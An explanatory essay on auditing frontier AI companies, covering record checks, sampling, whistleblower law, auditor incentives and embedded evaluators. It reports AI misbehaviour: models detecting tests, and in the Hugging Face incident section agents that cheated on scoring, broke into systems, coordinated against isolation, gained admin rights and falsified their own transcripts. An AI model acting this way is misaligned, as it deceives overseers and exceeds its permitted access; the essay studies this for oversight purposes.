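Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose this recognition reduces the share of hidden objectives that the test catches from 60% to 10%, the same as its false alarm rate. A model that passes would still have a 5% chance of having a hidden objective, the same as before the test. Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously.

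Auditors disagree about how useful it is to sample a model's behavior outside tests. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and should find a way to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Transluce found that models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. They tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to be from an AI lab, although the average effect was small.

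Both seem to be right, and an auditor could use both methods. Pellworth's logs of real use would show whether the model behaves as it did in the tests, and the tests cover situations that no customer has created yet. Neither method would help much with a harmful behaviour that is rare in both the logs and the tests.

### Misconduct that no model test can reveal

Testing a model can expose some misreported results, but it can't show that the company chose the most flattering one. Suppose Pellworth ran a test on which a lower score looks better. It ran the test ten times, each time on 100 new tasks, and published only the lowest score. If the model's true success rate is 30%, the lowest of ten scores will be about 23%. An auditor who repeats the test once and gets 30% will see a gap of 7 points, which could easily be luck. With several thousand tasks, the auditor could show that the published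 figure is too low, but not that Pellworth had nine other results.

A test of the model cannot show what the managers knew about a harmful product. Skipped tests, weak security and risky use of unreleased models leave no trace in the model, so a test can show only how much harm these failures could do. If Pellworth skipped its safety tests, its model will get the same score from the auditor as if Pellworth had run them all on time.

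## What records, logs and staff can reveal about the company

Skipped tests leave no trace in the model, but an auditor can find them by comparing dates in Pellworth's records. Auditors can check other promises the same way.

### From a promise to a record

To check a company's conduct, the auditor takes each promise and works out what record should exist if the company kept that promise. The auditor then looks for a second record of the same events, one that different people control.

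| Promise | Record that should exist | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model before staff use it | Dated test results and a signed approval | Server logs of the first use by an employee |
| Report test results fairly | A list of every test run | Compute records, since each run uses chips |
| Let only twenty people copy the weights | The list of people with permission | The log of actual copying |
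| Watch unreleased models that run unattended | Alerts, and notes on what staff did about them | Records of which models were running overnight |
| Act on warnings about a harmful product | The decision and the reasons for it | Customer complaints, and interviews with whoever gave the warning |

A manager who controls two records can make them agree. Pellworth's testing team could backdate a report, but it probably couldn't change the server logs, which another department uses to divide up the computing bill. To hide the delay, the team would need that department's help, and anyone who helped might later mention it.

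Suppose the auditor picks one model and traces it from the approval decision to the usage logs. The approval form is dated March 4 and the first employee used the model on March 5, but the test results are dated March 19. The auditor separately interviews the manager who signed the form and the engineer who ran the tests, and asks each what results existed on March 4. There may have been an earlier round of tests, in which case the engineer should be able to produce the files. Or the manager may have signed because tests were scheduled, though none had been run.

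From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 state law, will require auditors of large frontier developers to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. Interviews are important for judging that power, because a form that requires the safety lead's signature doesn't show whether the safety lead has ever refused to sign.

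### How many records to check

Pellworth may have thousands of access permissions, test runs and alerts, so the auditor usually checks a sample. If a share r of the records is in breach and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a fraction r of a company's records are in breach, a random sample of n records has a (1 − r)^n chance of containing no breaches. At a breach rate of 2%, a sample of 149 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.98^149 is about 0.05. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the breach rate, which gives 150 records for a rate of 2% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

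If an auditor samples records at random, the total number hardly matters. A sample of 149 works almost as well for 100,000 records as for 5,000.

If auditors find no breaches in a sample of 149 records, Pellworth's breach rate is probably below 2%, though it may still have broken some promises. That is good enough for a rule such as closing the accounts of employees who leave, where an occasional lapse does little harm, but not for a rule where a single breach could be a disaster. If one record out of 5,000 shows somebody copying the model's weights without permission, a sample of 149 has only a 3% chance of including it.

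The auditor should check every release decision, since there are only a few each year. Software can compare all 5,000 records of weights being copied with the list of people who have permission to copy them. The auditor should sample only records that a human has to read and think about.

### Records that the company chose or never made

In the formula, r is the breach rate among the records the auditor can draw from, which may differ from the rate across the company. Suppose 100 of Pellworth's 5,000 records are in breach, and Pellworth gives the auditor 1,000 "typical" records that include none of those 100. Then r is zero, and the auditor could read all 1,000 without finding a breach.

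The formula also fails if the breach left no record. A model that was never tested has no test report, so it can't appear in a sample of test reports, however large.

Financial auditors deal with this by checking in both directions. An auditor can start from Pellworth's list of tests and look for the output files, which will be missing for any test that never took place. The auditor can also start from the server logs and look for a test report for every model that employees used. The first check alone would miss models that employees used but the company never tested, which is the misconduct that matters most here.

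### Why the date and history of a record matter

If Pellworth writes its account of the tests only when the auditor asks for it a year later, the account depends on people's memories and on what they would now like to be true. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the proposed FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

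A record made at the time is of little use if somebody has since changed it. One safeguard is to include in each log entry a checksum of the one before, so anyone who changes entry 50 also has to change every later entry. Pellworth owns the log and could do that in seconds. But if it sends the latest checksum to the auditor every evening, an altered log will no longer match the checksums the auditor holds. The auditor can't learn what the log contains from a checksum, so Pellworth has no good reason to refuse.

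This method shows only that nobody has altered the log. The original entry could have been false, or staff could have left something out. The method also works only if the company keeps the log. The Illinois law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it sets no such period for the underlying test logs.

AI developers have another problem that most companies don't. Their own models may be able to alter the logs.

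### How METR reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not aware of it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mostly from logs. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them:

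- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through an internal service, which they had turned into a message board;
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning;
- conversations with nine of its researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, to help with the reading.

METR took no payment. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each set of data. It also could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and closed it to research.

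The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. They also worked out the order of events. Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and then looked for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

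OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to look for culprits but a poor way to count the agents that took part. After METR noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It found these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

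METR then checked in the other direction by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The agents had also experimented with falsifying their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR acknowledged that successful tampering might leave no sign in a transcript.

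METR had similar doubts about the messages because by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied them, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. Earlier messages were lost on July 6, before the attack, when OpenAI replaced the service while dealing with a security problem. For the days before July 6, METR had one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

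The investigators could not read all the transcripts, since many were millions of tokens long. They had most of them read by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the activity. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

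Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's models instead. That would be a sensible precaution in future, although a different model could make its own mistakes.

### What the investigation left out

The scope limited the review more than the gaps in the logs did. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and METR agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI had investigated. It learned a lot about the agents but much less about the company. Auditors of OpenAI would have to ask who approved restarting the experiments on July 7, and what that person knew about the security problem.

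OpenAI's own report also covers the events before and after the attack. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings. But METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also said they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

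The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. One LessWrong reader wanted to go further and have the law require outside investigations of serious incidents.

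### What employees can add

An engineer who knows that the test results date from March 19 can direct the auditor to the right file, which a random sample might miss.

Employees have a good record of exposing fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. The comparison is slightly unfair to auditors because it leaves out frauds they prevent or stop early. Most of these frauds were against investors, and employees may behave differently when the victims are strangers.

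Employees who speak up take a large risk. In about four-fifths of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. An auditor can reduce the risk by interviewing thirty people, some picked at random, without a manager in the room. If the auditor interviews only the person who complained, everybody will know who it was.

### Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois

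California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors, except any director accused in the report.

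The rules on proof are fairly generous to employees. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that employees can hardly calculate this in advance. But a Pellworth engineer who reports the skipped tests would not need to calculate it. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law, and LawAI concludes that any employee who reasonably believes this has happened is protected when reporting it to the authorities.

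LawAI finds bigger gaps in whom SB 53 protects and how it penalizes retaliation. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use them for safety testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter the company more than the fine.

Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and are mostly the same as California's. Both states require an anonymous reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents the channel as an improvement on California's law. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

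California's list of people an employee can safely tell does not include a private auditor, so an audit contract there could include a promise not to punish staff for what they say. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of its AI law. That protection seems to cover an interview with an auditor, because it does not limit whom the employee may tell. However, the Illinois AI law does not set fines for retaliation.

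### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Some employees take their concerns to the public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are racing towards superintelligence (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

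David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

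An auditor can't check a claim like "the culture is broken" against a server log, and people who resign in protest may remember the worst weeks most clearly. But Robinson would know which of the 12 launches left the least time for testing, and an auditor could then check the dates. Coxon might be able to do the same for training runs. Auditors should probably interview departing safety staff routinely, whether or not those staff have complained in public.

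### Paying people to come forward

Shapira and Zingales argue that reporting a problem inside the company works when the company loses money by ignoring it, as with theft by staff, but works much less well when the company profits from the problem. Many people at DuPont knew about the pollution, and some raised it internally, but none of them alerted the outside world. One later explained that he would not go against the employer whose pay supported his family. Instead, an employee of DuPont's supplier, 3M, went to the regulator and set off the events that exposed the chemical.

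Shapira and Zingales propose paying informants, as the American False Claims Act does. Under that law, a private person can bring a "qui tam" suit against a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission instead rewards people for tips and decides whether to bring a case itself. Shapira and Zingales prefer qui tam where the regulator may be too close to the industry, because the informant can sue without waiting for the regulator to act.

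Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Qui tam suits, which can earn whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards could also attract false accusations, which is another reason to have logs that an auditor can check.

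For AI developers, the main difficulty with rewarding informants out of fines is that the fines are too small. Shapira and Zingales suspect that somebody at DuPont would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. The Illinois law caps the fine for a repeated violation at $3 million, so an informant's 15% share would be at most $450,000. A senior researcher could lose more than that in pay and shares if the few companies that do this work would no longer hire them. A 15% share would reach $10 million only if the fine were about $67 million.

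## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Good records won't deter Pellworth if the auditor leaves the bad news out of the report. Suppose the auditor finds that Pellworth didn't test its model until two weeks after staff began using it. The auditor may hesitate to report this, because Pellworth chose the auditor, pays its fee, and can hire a different one next year.

The auditor faces much the same calculation as the company. Suppose the audit earns it a profit of $300,000 a year and would normally continue for another four years. If reporting the late tests creates a 60% chance that Pellworth goes elsewhere, reporting them costs the auditor an expected 0.6 × 4 × $300,000 = $720,000. If the auditor keeps quiet, there may be a 5% chance that somebody finds out, and the scandal would cost it $10 million in lawsuits and lost clients. The expected loss from keeping quiet is therefore $500,000,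 which is less than the loss from reporting. But if somebody rechecked enough of the auditor's work to raise the 5% to 20%, the expected loss from keeping quiet would rise to $2 million, and the auditor would do better financially by reporting.

Few auditors are that calculating, but the pressure can affect honest people too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

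### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and her co-authors tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, because state inspections seemed to be failing. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

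The court's safeguards require audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, bar firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports.

Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the average price of a report was about 24,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

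The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The economists left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the plants paid nothing.
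- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements at the same spots in the plant, typically ten days later. The auditors knew about the 20% but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

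Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked believable. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, at about 6%.

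About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an accurate report.

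Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives made the difference, rather than the new system attracting more honest auditors.

### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They began paying auditors for accuracy a year later and found evidence that this helped further, but they did not randomise it separately.

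They argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If the plant still chooses its auditor, repeat measurements are a weak deterrent because a reputation for leniency still wins customers. If the fee is too low to cover real measurements, a randomly assigned auditor still won't take them. And if nobody checks the work, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money and take a bribe as well. Doing the job properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new system paid only about 21,000 more, so the extra money alone gave the average auditor no reason to measure anything.

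Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with each client, and auditors faced the threat of being struck off. Both safeguards were in force at the plants where 29% of audits were false.

### From chimneys to AI models

A second measurement of sulphur dioxide usually settles a dispute over the first, because everyone agrees on what to measure and how. A second check can also settle some questions about AI developers, such as how many people can copy Pellworth's weights or when a test took place. If one auditor counts twenty people with access and another counts sixty in the same list, at least one of them has made a mistake.

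Judgements of risk are harder to check. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey can confirm that error. But METR also judged that the survey was too small and poorly worded to be much use as evidence, and that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

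An earlier auditor who had approved Anthropic's argument would have been right about the risk but wrong about the reasoning, and it isn't obvious how a Gujarat-style bonus should treat this. If pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, the first would have a reason to write whatever they expected the second to conclude.

Methods also differ more in AI than in Gujarat, where the auditors and the engineers used the same standard procedures. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two auditors who try equally hard may get different scores from the same model. The model may also have changed before the second auditor arrives, so Pellworth would have to keep a copy of the version the first auditor tested.

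Alternatively, a supervisor can plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for doing this secretly and at random. A supervisor could arrange with a few people at Pellworth to put a false approval date in the records, or a model with a planted behaviour in the sample. An auditor who then certifies that everything is in order has clearly failed. This works best for faults that the supervisor can think of in advance.

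### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the inspection of auditors

Unlike the Gujarat system, American financial auditing still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate body has inspected the auditors' work. The United States created this body after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts in partnerships it set up for the purpose.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. One of the firm's accounting specialists, Carl Bass, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its work for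 Enron.

Andersen as a whole had little reason to take this risk. It earned about $9 billion a year, so Enron's fees were less than 1% of its revenue, and its business depended on a reputation for honesty. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner who ran the audit. In autumn 2001, as regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had practically ceased to exist.

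So an auditor with a valuable reputation can still lose it to protect one client. In the earlier example, the audit firm bears the $10 million loss from a scandal, but the partner in charge may be thinking mainly about this year's bonus.

Before Enron's collapse, the big accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean result. Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under government supervision. It decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Listed companies and brokers must pay a levy to fund it, so no single audit firm or client can cut its budget.

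The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for the published opinion. They can do this without repeating the whole audit.

The inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence in 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate was lower at the four largest American firms, falling from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

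These figures probably make auditors look worse than they are, because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier audits. A gap in the auditor's evidence also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, more than two decades after Enron, the biggest firms failed to support their opinion in one in five inspected audits, even though they knew inspectors would come every year. Inspection seems to have improved auditing without removing the problem.

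Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, another of the largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed and improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Pellworth could gain in the same way from knowing which of its models an auditor would pick.

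Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Its standards would need government approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. At present, no such body oversees the auditors of AI developers.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They were worried about trade secrets reaching their rivals.

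Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had company laptops, desks in its offices, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. It also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described agreements with four groups. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

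| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents | A specific task for each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally |
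| Redaction | Predefined categories, such as customer data and model designs; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information; Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | However long the redactions take | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Ending | No end date, but the access is voluntary | Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months; an extension needs OpenAI's consent |

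METR has wider access at Anthropic than any of the assessors have at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

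Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

Apollo's rules on interviews matter a lot for catching skipped tests. Apollo may talk to employees on a list OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would presumably discourage an engineer who wants to report something quietly. Apollo also may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Seeking a second source is sensible, but here that source can be the company under review. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

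The rule on internal models is a bigger restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not learn what Transluce finds. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. The committee can do more with the full report than the public can with part of it, provided its members are willing to overrule the company's executives.

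Anthropic's narrow categories for redaction don't apply to all of METR's work there either. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment of how far AI has sped up the company's research. Under the October terms for embedded staff, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. That gives Anthropic some reason to redact sparingly, since readers will be suspicious if METR objects.

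Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Depending on a company without taking its money

A nonprofit auditor that charges no fee still needs the company's permission to do its work. METR gets its money from donations, but several developers have also given it access to their models and let it use them for free. If Anthropic withdrew its access, METR would keep its income but lose much of its ability to do its job.

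METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot review of four developers, acknowledges that METR needed good relations with the companies and that this affected its process and some of its judgement calls. METR acknowledged a similar concern when it reviewed the Hugging Face break-in.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the people they check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large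 banks, arguing that a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, it published its finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. The November assessment also caused public alarm about how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and some people called for new regulation.

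But in May METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk. Nobody yet knows what either company would do if an embedded assessor reported, the week before a major release, that the model was too dangerous to use. Pellworth's auditor would be in a similar position, but its fee would also be at stake.

### Possible remedies

A company can influence its auditor in several ways, and most remedies address only some of them. In the opening example, reporting the late tests costs the auditor an expected $720,000 because Pellworth decides who gets next year's work.

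Random assignment removes most of that loss. If a public body draws the auditor at random from an approved list each year, Pellworth can't reward leniency or punish honesty. The body would have to exclude auditors with a conflict of interest, and Pellworth might abuse this by objecting to every strict auditor. Giving Pellworth a small, fixed number of objections, like those American lawyers have when choosing a jury, would limit this abuse.

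Pooling fees doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a company if the company still chooses the auditor. Suppose every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors, but Pellworth picks its own. The auditor would still lose $720,000 by being honest, because future payments from the fund would go to whichever auditor Pellworth chose. A pool does prevent a company from bargaining the fee down until the auditor can't afford to do the work, as plants did in Gujarat. But if the developers run the pool together, auditors will have a reason to please the whole industry.

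A compulsory industry fee has paid for the PCAOB's inspectors for decades. A similar fee of $3 million a year from each of ten frontier developers would raise $30 million a year, enough for a moderately deep audit of all ten several times over at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

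Fixed terms help if they stop the company from dismissing its auditor early. If Pellworth had to keep its auditor for five years, the auditor could report bad news in the first year without losing the next four years' work. Near the end of the term, though, the auditor would start to think about renewal, so the term should not be renewable. Even then, the auditor might want a reputation for leniency to attract other companies. Gujarat's three-year limit had this weakness, because the audit firm soon needed a new client, which could ask the old one how strict the firm had been.

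Very short terms make the same problem worse. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may well be scrupulous, but an evaluator in that position is negotiating its next assessment while still writing its report on the first.

An examiner on a nonprofit's salary might also go easy on Pellworth in the hope of working there next year at several times the pay. Cooling-off periods reduce this temptation by making examiners wait before taking such a job. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions, because someone who has just left Pellworth may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues or their own work. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

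These rules usually cover individuals, but a company can also buy the whole evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is to its credit, but any evaluator whose owners would welcome such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers. An audit rule could forbid a developer from buying its evaluator for some years after the work ends.

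Public auditors would be civil servants funded by the legislature, so Pellworth could not choose, pay or dismiss them. But politicians could interfere, and scarce experts are expensive, which is why Brundage and colleagues prefer private firms. Politicians may also want to shield a national champion from bad news. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its public inspections seemed to be failing.

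For AI, the most promising combination is probably close to the one in the experiment. An outside body would assign the auditor and pay it from a levy, and public inspectors would recheck a random sample of the work. A small team could do the rechecks, since they would mostly read other people's files. Pellworth's auditor would then gain little by keeping quiet and would face a 20% chance of a recheck.

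### The shortage of independent experts

Any way of choosing an auditor depends on having enough auditors to choose from. Only a few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside, and they have often worked with these companies before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists Apollo's earlier projects with OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo is better at the job because of this experience, but it is also less of an outsider.

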